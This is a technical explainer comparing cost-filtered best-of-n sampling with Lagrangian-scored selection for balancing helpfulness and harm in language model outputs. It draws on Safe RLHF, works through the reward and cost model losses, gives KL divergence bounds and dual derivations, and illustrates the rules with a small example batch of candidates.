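# Cost-filtered best-of-n sampling versus Lagrangian-scored selection

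## Sampling several responses and scoring each for helpfulness and harm

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and the system running it draws a response at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore yield a careful answer on one draw and a harmful one on the next. Best-of-n sampling uses this variation by drawing n responses to the prompt, scoring each, and returning only the one with the highest score.

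The language model that produces the responses is the base model. Each response to the prompt is a candidate, and the n candidates together form a batch. Let x stand for the prompt, y₁ to yₙ for the candidates, and r(x, y) for the number that a separate scoring model gives to response y. The rule is then:

return the yᵢ with the largest r(x, yᵢ), for i = 1, …, n

Best-of-n sampling does not change the base model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Rejection sampling generates and scores responses in the same way but then trains the model further on the highest-scoring ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) draws this distinction and notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat models often use techniques related to best-of-n, spending extra computation on each query. An operator can get different behaviour by swapping the scoring model without changing the base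 model, but every answer requires n generations.

Larger batches raise the expected score, but each extra candidate adds less than the one before. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) starts from this trade-off between reward and computation. If the highest-scoring of n responses is compared with one fresh response from the base model, all n + 1 responses come from the same distribution, so the fresh one has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the best, and otherwise the batch's winner beats it. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that n/(n + 1) is an upper bound on this win rate. The bound is 80% for four candidates, about 95% for twenty and about 99% for a hundred, so going from twenty to a hundred takes five times the computation and raises the bound by less than four percentage points.

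Win rate measures the gain from selection, while KL divergence measures how far selection moves the output distribution from the base model's. KL divergence is the average, over responses produced by selection, of the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under selection to its probability under the base model. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as selection favours responses that are rare under the base model.

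Researchers had commonly given the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model as exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 2.05 for n = 20. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound. For example, if the base model gives the same response on every draw, choosing the best of twenty changes nothing and the true divergence is 0.

### Why helpfulness and harm get separate scores

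Best-of-n selects the response with the highest score, but for many prompts a single score has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness when the two conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and warns of the legal risks, while another gives a full, well-organized answer. The second response is more helpful but also more harmful. Raters who can only say which response is "better" must each decide how much harm outweighs how much help, and they may decide differently. Their trade-offs become part of the score and can't be adjusted afterwards.

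Dai and colleagues at Peking University therefore asked about helpfulness and harm separately. Their crowdworkers first marked each question-and-answer pair as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. A pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. The workers then ranked two responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Since the safety marks did not depend on the ranking, both responses could be safe, or both unsafe.

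Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made the raters somewhat more consistent. They agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, against 61.65% when the researchers asked for one overall preference on responses from the same round. In spot checks, the researchers' approval rate for the workers' labels was at least 90% with separate questions and below 80% with the single question. Even with separate questions, raters disagreed on about one pair in three, which adds noise to the training of any model that learns from their rankings.

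Separate scores for helpfulness and harm also let a system set the balance between them when it selects a response at run time, an advantage that matters more here than rater agreement. A medical service and a fiction-writing tool can therefore use the same pair of scoring models with different limits on harm.

### How the two scoring models learn

The reward model scores helpfulness and the cost model scores harm, so a good response has a high reward and a low cost. Dai and colleagues built both from LLaMA-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number.

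The reward model learns from comparisons alone. Each training example holds a prompt x, the response y that raters found more helpful, and the other response y′. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical account of paired comparisons, turns the difference between two scores into a probability that raters prefer y. It does so through the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. Training then minimises the average, over all pairs, of

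reward loss = −log σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )

If the model scores the preferred response 2 points above the other, the implied probability of the raters' choice is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores the preferred response 2 points below the other, the loss is 2.13. Training moves the scores towards the raters' order, with a stronger push where the model has the order badly wrong.

This formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change the loss. A reward of 5 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other rewards, such as when it ranks a response above one with a reward of 3. This is sufficient for best-of-n because it only compares candidates for the same prompt and does not need an absolute measure of quality.

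Harm is different. An operator needs to know whether a response is acceptable at all, and the least harmful of five harmful responses is still harmful. This is where the safe and unsafe marks come in. For the cost model, let y be the more harmful response of a pair and y′ the less harmful one. Let s be +1 if the workers marked y as harmful and −1 if they marked it as harmless, and let s′ do the same for y′. The loss that Dai and colleagues use for each pair is

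cost loss = −log σ( c(x, y) − c(x, y′) ) − log σ( s · c(x, y) ) − log σ( s′ · c(x, y′) )

The first term has the same form as the reward loss and ranks the two responses. The other two terms make zero the boundary between harmless and harmful. A response with a cost of −4 adds 0.02 to the loss if the workers marked it harmless and 4.02 if they marked it harmful, so training pushes the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. Dai and colleagues describe this as comparing each response with an imaginary one that is on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. Nobody has to write the imaginary response, because the workers' marks already show which side of the border each real response is on.

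A cost of at most 0 is thus meant to indicate that a response is safe. By the same formula, σ(c) is the probability that a response with cost c is harmful. This is 88% for a cost of 2, 2% for a cost of −4, and 38% for a cost of −0.5, which still counts as safe.

A cost of 0 marks the line of harm only if the training puts it there. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also draws the line at 0. But Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, say they trained their cost model with the standard Bradley–Terry objective, and comparisons alone leave the zero of the cost scale as arbitrary as the zero of the reward scale. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, train a classifier on safe and unsafe labels instead of comparisons, with scores between 0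 and 1, because they argue that pairwise training can push harmless responses above zero. Anyone who sets a limit on cost therefore needs to know how the cost model was trained.

In the first round of *Safe RLHF*, the reward model ranked 78.13% of test pairs in the same order as human raters, and the cost model ranked 74.47% in the same order. The cost model was much better at telling safe responses from unsafe ones, with 95.62% correct. Dai and colleagues later trained models on balanced data from all three rounds, and accuracy on safety labels was lower, at 85.83%. The later rounds included prompts that researchers had written specifically to provoke unsafe responses, which probably made the labels harder to predict.

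### From steering training to choosing among candidates

*Safe RLHF* is a training method. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model's weights so that its responses earn higher scores from a reward model, and Dai and colleagues added the cost model as a constraint. They first aimed to maximize expected reward while keeping the cost of every response to every prompt at or below 0. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee that limit for every possible response, so they limited the average cost instead.

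They enforced that limit with the Lagrangian method, a standard technique for maximising one quantity while keeping another within bounds. It multiplies the cost by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the reward. During training, λ rose when the average cost was above its limit and fell when it was below.

Three rounds of training cut the share of harmful responses from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, from 53.08% to 2.45% on Dai and colleagues' own evaluation prompts, as judged by crowdworkers. Human ratings of helpfulness also rose. Dai and colleagues also tried holding the weight on cost fixed throughout training, at seven values between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable weight, with GPT-4 as the judge. This comparison involved a model that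 was changing as it trained, so it does not show that a fixed weight is a poor way to choose among responses from a model that stays the same.

Changing from a limit on every response to a limit on the average lets harmless responses offset harmful ones. A harmful response with a cost of 4 and a harmless one with a cost of −4 average 0, so together they satisfy an average limit of 0, although the harmful one would fail the same limit applied to every response. Dai and colleagues tightened the average limit from 0 to −3 in their second and third rounds.

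Both versions of the constraint carry over to best-of-n, where the base model is fixed and the only decision left is which candidate to return. Write rᵢ and cᵢ for the reward and cost of candidate i. The cost filter applies a limit to each response separately. It discards every candidate whose cost exceeds a threshold d, then takes the highest reward among the rest:

cost filter: return the candidate with the largest rᵢ among those with cᵢ ≤ d

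Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a version of this rule in which a response passes when its safety score is high enough, rather than when its cost is low enough. In their main experiments, the safety scores come from Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and the rewards come from a reward model released by the *Safe RLHF* project.

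The other rule keeps every candidate in play and charges each one for its cost:

Lagrangian score: return the candidate with the largest rᵢ − λcᵢ, where λ ≥ 0

Here λ is the number of reward units that one unit of cost is worth. At λ = 2, a candidate whose cost is one unit higher than another's needs more than two extra units of reward to win. Chittepu and colleagues apply this score to batches of twenty candidates from a frozen base model and choose λ to keep the average cost within a budget τ. The threshold d limits the cost of a single response, while τ limits the average cost over many prompts and responses.

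A small invented batch shows the two rules at work. It has five candidates for one prompt, and the threshold is d = 0.

| Candidate | Reward r | Cost c |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 3 |
| C | 5 | −0.5 |
| D | 4 | −4 |
| E | 3 | −1 |

The cost filter returns C. The Lagrangian score returns A or D, depending on λ, but never C, because an even mix of A and D would have a higher average reward and a lower average cost than C.

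## Discarding costly candidates, then taking the highest reward

For each prompt, the cost filter works as follows:

1. Sample n candidates from the base model.
2. Score the cost of every candidate.
3. Keep the feasible candidates, which are those with a cost of at most d, and discard the rest.
4. Score the reward of the feasible candidates only.
5. Return the feasible candidate with the highest reward. If there is none, return a signal that the batch is infeasible, so that the system can use a fallback such as a refusal.

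Ties can be broken arbitrarily. Wachi and colleagues call this rule constrained best-of-N, but they write it with safety scores instead of costs. If g is their safety score and b is the lowest score that passes, setting c = −g and d = −b converts their version to this one. In their main experiments, g is one minus the probability of "unsafe" from Llama Guard 3, and b is 0.95, so a candidate is feasible if its predicted probability of being unsafe is at most 5%.

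*LaMDA* (2022) describes an early use of the same rule in a Google dialogue model. The developers trained the model to rate its own candidates for safety and for three aspects of quality. The system dropped every candidate whose safety rating fell below a threshold, ranked the rest by 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting), and returned the top one. Each rating took only a few extra tokens because the model had already processed the response.

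If separate models score cost and reward, computing rewards only in step 4 saves some computation. When 6 of 20 candidates are feasible, the filter computes 20 cost scores and 6 reward scores, while Lagrangian-scored selection computes 20 of each.

### How the threshold changes the answer

The batch of five candidates from the previous section gives a different answer at each of these thresholds:

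| Threshold d | Feasible candidates | Returned | Its reward | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | none | fallback | – | – |
| −1 | D, E | D | 4 | −4 |
| 0 | C, D, E | C | 5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | A, C, D, E | A | 9 | 2 |

The selected candidate changes in jumps as the threshold d rises. In this batch, the filter returns C at every d from −0.5 up to just below 2. At d = 2, A becomes feasible and is selected, which raises the reward from 5 to 9 and the cost from −0.5 to 2. No threshold makes the filter return B or E, because A is feasible whenever B is and has a higher reward, and D beats E in the same way.

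Loosening the threshold never lowers the reward of the returned response, because it only adds candidates to the comparison. If an added candidate is selected, its cost is above the old threshold, and so above the cost of the previous selection. Each change of selection therefore raises both reward and cost. These changes happen at different thresholds for different batches, so averages over many prompts change more smoothly than the result for any one prompt.

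### How many candidates still compete

The reward model ranks only the feasible candidates, and there may be far fewer than n of them. Their number depends on the pass rate q, the probability that a response sampled for a given prompt is feasible. Since the base model samples each candidate independently, the number of feasible candidates has a binomial distribution with mean nq. With n = 20 and q = 0.3, the mean is 6, and about 78% of batches have between 4 and 8.

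An operator who generates twenty candidates at this pass rate therefore gets roughly a best-of-6. The best of six feasible candidates beats a fresh feasible response at most 6/7 of the time, or 86%, compared with 95% for the best of twenty. Getting twenty feasible candidates on average would take about 67 generations. At q = 0.05, a batch of twenty has one feasible candidate on average, so there are often fewer than two for the reward model to compare.

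Measured pass rates can be much higher than this, even on harmful requests. Wachi and colleagues sampled responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prompts from three benchmarks of harmful requests. On the 179 prompts they set aside for calibration, about 83% of responses passed Llama Guard 3 at the 0.95 threshold. At that rate, a batch of twenty would average between 16 and 17 feasible candidates. But the 83% is an average over prompts, while q is specific to each prompt and can be far lower where the base model tends to comply.

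### What filtering does to the output distribution

The feasible candidates are independent draws from the filtered distribution, which is the base model's distribution restricted to feasible responses and rescaled to add up to 1:

filtered probability of y = (base probability of y) / q if c(x, y) ≤ d, and 0 otherwise

With q = 0.3, a feasible response that the base model gives 3% of the time has a probability of 10% after filtering. Filtering multiplies the probability of every feasible response by the same factor, so a feasible response that was twice as likely as another remains twice as likely.

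*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of cut while the model is still writing, to each possible next token (a word or word fragment). A classifier predicts how likely the response is to end up safe if the model chooses that token. The method sets the probability of tokens that score below a threshold to zero and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. Einbinder and colleagues contrast this with methods that multiply each token's probability by an exponential function of its safety score, which also changes the relative probabilities of acceptable tokens.

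Filtering whole responses can have wider effects than blocking unwanted tokens. Suppose a rule forbids the word "bad", and the base model starts half its responses with "The" and half with "My". The forbidden word appears in 90% of the responses that start with "The" and 10% of those that start with "My". Filtering keeps 5% of the original total from the first group and 45% from the second, so only one feasible response in ten starts with "The". Blocking "bad" when the model would write it still leaves half the responses starting with "The". *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar constraint to show that removing a token step by step gives a different distribution from filtering complete texts.

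They also show that the filtered distribution is the closest to the base model, in KL divergence, of all distributions that produce only feasible responses. The reason is an identity that *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, proves in a few lines. Let s be any distribution that produces only feasible responses. The base probability of a feasible response is q times its filtered probability, so the ratio of s to the base probability is 1/q times the ratio of s to the filtered probability. Taking logarithms and averaging over s gives:

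KL(s from base) = log(1/q) + KL(s from filtered)

The first term is the same for every choice of s. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when s is the filtered distribution. So conditioning the base model on passing the filter gives a KL divergence of exactly log(1/q). With the natural logarithm, this is 0.69 when half of all responses pass, 1.20 when 30% pass and 4.61 when 1% pass.

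Choosing by reward adds the second term. If m candidates are feasible, the selected response is the best of m draws from the filtered distribution. The bound that Beirami and colleagues prove for best-of-n then applies with m in place of n, so the second term is at most log m − (m − 1)/m. The term is close to this bound when the model is unlikely to produce the same response twice in a batch, as is usual with long answers.

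When n = 20, q = 0.3 and exactly six candidates are feasible, conditioning contributes 1.20 and choosing the best of six adds at most log 6 − 5/6, or 0.96, for a total of at most 2.16. The table gives both parts for other pass rates, assuming twenty candidates of which the average number are feasible.

| Pass rate q | Feasible candidates, on average | KL from filtering | Most that choosing by reward can add |
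|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 | 0.11 | 1.95 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.69 | 1.40 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2.30 | 0.19 |

Nearly all of the shift away from the base model comes from selecting for reward when pass rates are high, and from meeting the cost threshold when q = 0.1.

The total of 2.16 is slightly above the bound of 2.05 for plain best-of-20, but it applies only to batches with exactly six feasible candidates. The best-of-20 bound holds for any scoring rule, including one that ranks every feasible candidate above every infeasible one and orders the feasible ones by reward. This rule picks the same response as the cost filter unless a batch has no feasible candidates, which happens about once in 1,250 batches at these settings. The cost filter's divergence across all batches is therefore also at most about 2.05. Adding the filter hardly changes how far the output can move from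 the base model, but meeting the threshold now accounts for 1.20 of that divergence, which leaves at most about 0.85 for raising the reward.

### What the threshold guarantees

Every response that the cost filter returns has a measured cost of at most d. This holds for every prompt, whatever the base model, batch size or mix of prompts, because the filter checks each response before returning it. The guarantee applies only to the cost model's score, so an unsafe response can still pass if the cost model gives it too low a score.

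A filter with threshold d keeps the cost of each returned response at or below d, so their average cost is also at or below d. Chittepu and colleagues instead limit the average cost to a budget τ, which they call a soft constraint, and this does not guarantee that any single response stays within τ.

Training alone can't give the same guarantee. Kim and colleagues point out that standard fine-tuning never reduces the probability of any token to exactly zero, so every response that the base model could produce remains possible, however unlikely. They also prove a more general limit. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, then for some models and constraints, no efficient model that writes token by token can reproduce the filtered distribution exactly.

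Kim and colleagues therefore include a run-time check in their own method, which samples until a response passes and returns that one. Sampling this way from the base model gives exactly the filtered distribution, but it takes 1/q samples on average, or about 3 at q = 0.3 and 100 at q = 0.01. To reduce that number, they train a second model to approximate the filtered distribution and sample from it instead. The cost filter draws a fixed number of samples, n, from the base model, so it has nothing to return if none of them pass.

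### What the filter leaves out of the choice

Once a candidate is feasible, its cost has no further effect. At d = 0, C and D both pass, and the filter returns C because its reward is 5 and D's is 4. But if the cost model was trained as in *Safe RLHF*, C has a 38% chance of being harmful and D only 2%. An operator who finds that risk unacceptable can lower d to −1, which excludes C but also every other response with a cost between −1 and 0, even those with a much higher reward.

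The filter also discards candidates regardless of how narrowly they fail. If A's cost were 0.1 instead of 2, the filter would still discard it at d = 0 and return C, giving up 4 points of reward to lower the cost by 0.6. The operator would not know about the loss, because the filter scores rewards only for feasible candidates. Scoring every candidate's reward on a sample of prompts would show how often this happens, but it would require the computation that step 4 saves for those prompts.

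*Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2025) provides some evidence that a fixed cutoff wastes information about risk. Its method assigns each candidate a probability of being returned, chosen to maximise helpfulness while limiting the combined risk of the mix relative to a safe fallback response. The paper compares this with a filter that removes candidates using a safety threshold and returns the most helpful one left. People judged 419 of 440 selections safe under the combined limit, compared with 338 of 440 for the filter at its best cutoff. Both methods used the same safety scores from Llama Guard 3, so the difference comes from how they used them. A drawback of the combined limit is that it can allow a response that would fail the cutoff if the rest of the mix carries little risk.

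## Ranking candidates by reward minus weighted cost

The Lagrangian score r − λc subtracts λ units of reward for each unit of cost, so it takes into account how far a feasible candidate is below the cost threshold, which the cost filter ignores. When λ = 0, the rule is ordinary best-of-n on reward. When λ is very high, it selects the candidate with the lowest cost and uses reward only to break ties.

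The right λ depends on the units of both scoring models. If a new reward model's scores are twice as large, λ must also double to keep the same choices. Adding a constant to every cost lowers every candidate's score by the same amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The rule therefore works with a cost model whose zero is arbitrary.

### How the choice changes with λ

These are the scores r − λc for the batch of five candidates at four weights:

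| λ | A | B | C | D | E | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | A |
| 0.5 | 8 | 5.5 | 5.25 | 6 | 3.5 | A |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 5.5 | 8 | 4 | D |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 5 | D |

A scores 9 − 2λ and D scores 4 + 4λ. These scores are equal at λ = 5/6, so A wins below that value and D wins above it. B and E never win, because A beats B on both reward and cost, and D beats E on both. C never wins either, because it beats A only when λ is above 1.6, where D beats them both.

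Raising λ in a fixed batch never raises the cost or the reward of the selected candidate. To see why, take two weights, λ and a larger one μ. Suppose the rule returns candidate i at λ and candidate j at μ. Each one has the highest score at its own weight, so:

rᵢ − λcᵢ ≥ rⱼ − λcⱼ

rⱼ − μcⱼ ≥ rᵢ − μcᵢ

Adding the two inequalities cancels the rewards and leaves (μ − λ)(cᵢ − cⱼ) ≥ 0. Since μ is larger than λ, cⱼ is at most cᵢ. The first inequality then gives rᵢ − rⱼ ≥ λ(cᵢ − cⱼ) ≥ 0, so rⱼ is at most rᵢ.

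The proof requires no assumptions about the base model or the scoring models, and it holds however the system breaks ties. Because the result holds for every batch, the average cost and average reward of the returned responses over any fixed set of batches also never rise as λ increases.

### Deriving the score from an average budget

An operator could choose λ by trial and error. Chittepu and colleagues instead derive it from a limit on average cost. They start with a problem about distributions over responses, which they call policies. Let π be any policy that can produce only responses the base model can produce. The problem is to

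maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π from base), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

where E is the average over prompts x and over responses y from π, and the KL divergence is also an average over prompts. The positive number β sets how much reward a policy must gain to justify moving away from the base model.

**The Lagrangian.** The next step replaces the limit with a charge for cost and a credit for the budget:

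L(π, λ) = E[r(x, y) − λc(x, y)] − β · KL(π from base) + λτ

This equals the original objective plus λ(τ − E[c]). For a policy within the budget, the added term is zero or positive. Let g(λ) be the highest value of L over all policies, including those that exceed the budget. Then g(λ) is at least the best objective value of any policy within the budget. Every λ gives an upper bound of this kind, and the dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest one.

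Chittepu and colleagues assume the Slater condition so that the lowest bound equals the best achievable value. The condition requires that some policy have an average cost strictly below τ. Since a policy can only change how often the base model's own responses appear, the condition fails if choosing the least harmful response to every prompt still leaves the average cost at τ or above.

**The best policy at a fixed λ.** With λ fixed, each prompt can be solved separately. Write s for the Lagrangian score r − λc. For each prompt, let Z be the average of exp(s/β) over responses from the base model, and define the tilted policy as:

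tilted probability of y = (base probability of y) × exp(s/β) / Z

Taking the logarithm of this formula and averaging over any policy π gives, for one prompt:

E[s] − β · KL(π from base) = β log Z − β · KL(π from tilted)

The term β log Z does not depend on π, and the last KL divergence is zero only when π is the tilted policy, so the tilted policy is the best one at this λ. Unlike filtering, tilting rules out no responses and makes higher-scoring ones more likely.

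**The dual function.** Averaging over prompts and adding back λτ gives a formula with a single unknown:

g(λ) = β · E[log Z] + λτ

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, had derived the same kind of formula for training, with one weight for each safety property. They also point out that the best policy for an arbitrary λ does not necessarily solve the constrained problem, so λ has to come from minimising g.

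**The slope.** Differentiating β log Z with respect to λ gives minus the average cost under the tilted policy. The slope of g is therefore

g′(λ) = τ − (average cost under the tilted policy)

The second derivative of g is the variance of the cost under the tilted policy, averaged over prompts and divided by β. A variance can't be negative, so g is convex and its slope never falls. The tilted policy's average cost therefore never rises as λ increases, just as in a fixed batch.

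If the slope at λ = 0 is zero or positive, tilting by reward alone meets the budget and the best λ is 0. Otherwise, the minimum is at the λ where the slope is zero and the average cost equals τ. Chittepu and colleagues find this λ by binary search on sampled responses.

### λ as the price of a tighter budget

To illustrate the solution, suppose there is one prompt and the base model has only two responses to it, A and D from the batch above, each with probability one half. If a policy returns A with probability p, its average cost is 2p − 4(1 − p). With a budget of τ = 0, p can be at most 2/3, where A is twice as likely as D.

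Tilting multiplies the odds of A against D by exp((5 − 6λ)/β). Setting this factor to 2 gives λ = (5 − β log 2)/6, or about 0.72 when β = 1. The tilted policy then returns A two-thirds of the time, with an average reward of 7.33 and an average cost of 0.

The weight λ is also a shadow price, the rate at which the best achievable objective improves as the budget τ loosens. In this example, raising τ from 0 to 0.1 improves the objective by about 0.07, or 0.72 per unit of budget. A λ of 0 means the budget does not restrict the policy, so loosening it would gain nothing. A very high λ means the budget is close to the lowest average cost the base model can reach, and tightening it further would give up a lot of reward.

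The same cost weight applies to every prompt, so the policy reduces cost most where doing so loses little reward. It may keep a high-cost response to another prompt if the alternatives there are much less helpful.

### What the budget promises

The budget τ limits average cost, as *Safe RLHF* does in training, so harmless responses can offset harmful ones. The average is also taken over prompts, so the average cost for a single prompt can exceed τ. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that controlling only the expected cost can miss rare but severe failures.

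The average cost also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose the tilted policy averages a cost of −5 on ordinary prompts and 1 on risky ones. If one prompt in six is risky, the average is −4. If one in three is risky, the average rises to −3, even though λ and the responses to each prompt haven't changed.

Setting a budget also requires a cost scale with a meaningful zero, although ranking candidates does not. If a cost model is trained only on comparisons, adding a different constant to its scores for each prompt doesn't change the training loss. Huang and colleagues therefore require the average score to improve on the base model's average by a set amount, instead of reaching an absolute level. The shifts affect both averages equally, so they cancel.

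### Does the result carry over to best-of-n?

The λ that minimises g makes the *tilted policy* meet the budget, but taking the top candidate from a finite batch generally gives a different distribution. Chittepu and colleagues nevertheless claim that λ has an exact interpretation in terms of expected cost for methods that choose among whole responses, including best-of-n.

In the example with two responses, A scores higher than D when λ is below 5/6. At λ = 0.72, best-of-20 therefore returns A whenever the batch contains it, which happens in all but about one batch in a million. The average cost of the returned responses is almost exactly 2, although the budget is 0. Changing β doesn't fix this, because the dual problem gives a λ below 5/6 for every positive β.

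The selection can also be too conservative, giving up reward to stay further under the budget than necessary. With τ = −2 and β = 1, the dual problem gives λ = 0.95, and best-of-20 returns D almost every time. Its average cost of −4 is well within the budget, but its average reward is 4, compared with 5.67 for the tilted policy.

The example is an extreme case because it has one prompt and two possible responses. With many prompts whose selected responses switch at different values of λ, the average cost of best-of-n changes more gradually, and the mismatch may be much smaller. The example still rules out exact agreement in general.

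Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while the tilted policy also depends on their size. Let F be the share of base-model responses that score below a given response. If ties are negligible, best-of-n multiplies the probability of that response by n · Fⁿ⁻¹. For n = 20, the factor is 20 at the very top, about 7.5 at the 95th percentile and about 0.00004 at the median. Doubling every score would leave these factors unchanged but would make the tilted policy favour high scores more strongly. For this reason, *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) measures how far best-of-n moves the distribution in KL divergence and then compares it with a tilt of the same strength, rather than treating it as a tilt on the raw score.

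For the two methods to agree exactly, n · Fⁿ⁻¹ must be proportional to exp(s/β) at every score. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that this happens only if the scores have one particular distribution:

F(s) = exp( (s − b) / (β(n − 1)) ) for scores s up to a maximum of b

With n = 20 and β = 1, half of the base model's responses would have to score within about 13 points of the maximum, a quarter would have to score more than 26 points below it, and so on. There is no reason to expect the Lagrangian score to follow this curve for every prompt, and changing λ also changes the distribution of scores.

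For long responses, best-of-n and the tilted policy can be close without being identical. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian et al., 2024) considers responses of m tokens and n = exp(δm) candidates, with δ fixed. It proves that the KL divergence between the two policies, divided by m, approaches zero as m grows. The proof assumes that the model generates each token independently and that a response's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, but they still require the response's score to be a sum of scores for short stretches of text.

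These results give limited support for a fixed batch of twenty. If a given δ requires 20 candidates for a 100-token response, it requires 400 for 200 tokens and 8,000 for 300. The divergence per token can also approach zero while the response's total divergence keeps growing. Reward and cost models score complete responses, and those scores may not be sums over tokens.

Yang and colleagues also ran simulations with randomly generated base distributions and rewards. The KL divergence between the two methods never exceeded 0.01 for any n up to 1,000 when there were more than 1,000 possible outputs, and it stayed below 0.5 when there were fewer than ten. This is encouraging because language models have vast numbers of possible responses, although random rewards are a poor stand-in for learned ones. By Pinsker's inequality, even a KL divergence of 0.01 allows the average costs to differ by up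 to 0.7 if costs span 10 units.

### Choosing at random in proportion to the tilt

A small change to the selection step brings best-of-n much closer to the tilted policy. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) samples n candidates as usual, then picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(s/β). This rule approaches ordinary best-of-n as β goes to zero and a single draw from the base model as β grows.

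For a fixed β, the KL divergence between soft best-of-n and the tilted policy shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If scores span one unit, the divergence is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n, where sinh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/2. With twenty candidates, this bound is about 0.07 at β = 0.5, but about 275 at β = 0.1, which is too large to be informative. The bound is weak when β is small, which is where the soft rule most resembles ordinary best-of-n. The paper concludes that ordinary best-of-n can't in general be guaranteed to approximate the tilted policy at a fixed n. In its example with three possible responses, best-of-n falls short of the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence until n reaches about 50.

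In the example with A and D, soft best-of-20 with β = 1 and λ = 0.72 returns A about 66% of the time. Its average cost is about −0.05, compared with almost 2 for ordinary best-of-20. It is slightly cautious here because a finite batch limits how far selection can move from the base model. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) prove in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* that the KL divergence of soft best-of-n from the base model never exceeds that of the tilted policy. The drawback is that soft best-of-n sometimes returns a candidate that doesn't have the highest score in the batch.

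Another approach draws the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution and returns the best candidate. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, when candidates' scores are uniformly distributed, this comes numerically close to the tilted policy's trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

Soft best-of-n also helps explain why the λ that Chittepu and colleagues calculate may work well in practice. They estimate g from K sampled responses per prompt. The slope of the estimate is τ minus a weighted average of the K costs, where each response's weight is proportional to exp(s/β) and equals the probability that soft best-of-K would pick it. So if the estimated slope reaches zero, soft best-of-K meets the budget exactly on the calibration responses. When β is small compared with the gaps between scores, almost all the weight falls on the top candidate,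 so the same λ is nearly right for ordinary best-of-K. In their tests with best-of-20, average cost was about 0.13 below most of the budgets that restricted the choice, but they had deliberately used a high estimate of λ, so this gap doesn't measure only the mismatch between soft and ordinary best-of-n.

### The problem that best-of-n does solve

Best-of-n with the Lagrangian score also has an exact guarantee that requires neither β nor the tilted policy. For any λ ≥ 0, no other rule that chooses one candidate from each of the same batches can achieve a higher average reward at the same or lower average cost.

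Selecting the candidate with the highest r − λc in every batch maximizes the average of r − λc across batches. Another rule with the same or lower average cost therefore can't have a higher average reward, because its average r − λc would then be higher too.

The mismatch with the tilted policy therefore affects which λ corresponds to a given τ, but the score is still the right way to rank candidates at the average cost it achieves. That cost never rises as λ increases, so an operator can measure the average cost of best-of-n itself at several weights and use the smallest weight that meets the budget. The average cost can skip some budgets. In the example with two responses, it drops from about 2 to about −4 at λ = 5/6, skipping τ = 0. To use such a budget fully, the system has to choose at random between the selections on either side of the jump.

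## When the two rules choose different responses

At a threshold of 0, the cost filter returns candidate C from the batch of five, while the Lagrangian score does not return C at any weight. The reason is easiest to see on a plot with cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis, where better candidates are higher and further left. D is at the far left, with a cost of −4 and a reward of 4. C is well to the right of D but only slightly higher, with a cost of −0.5 and a reward of 5. A is further right and much higher, with a cost of 2 and a reward of 9. E is below and to the right of D, and B is below and to the right of A.

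One candidate dominates another if its reward is at least as high and its cost at least as low, and it is strictly better on one of the two. A dominates B, and D dominates E, while A, C and D are undominated. Apart from ties, neither rule returns a dominated candidate, so they can disagree only about which undominated candidate to return.

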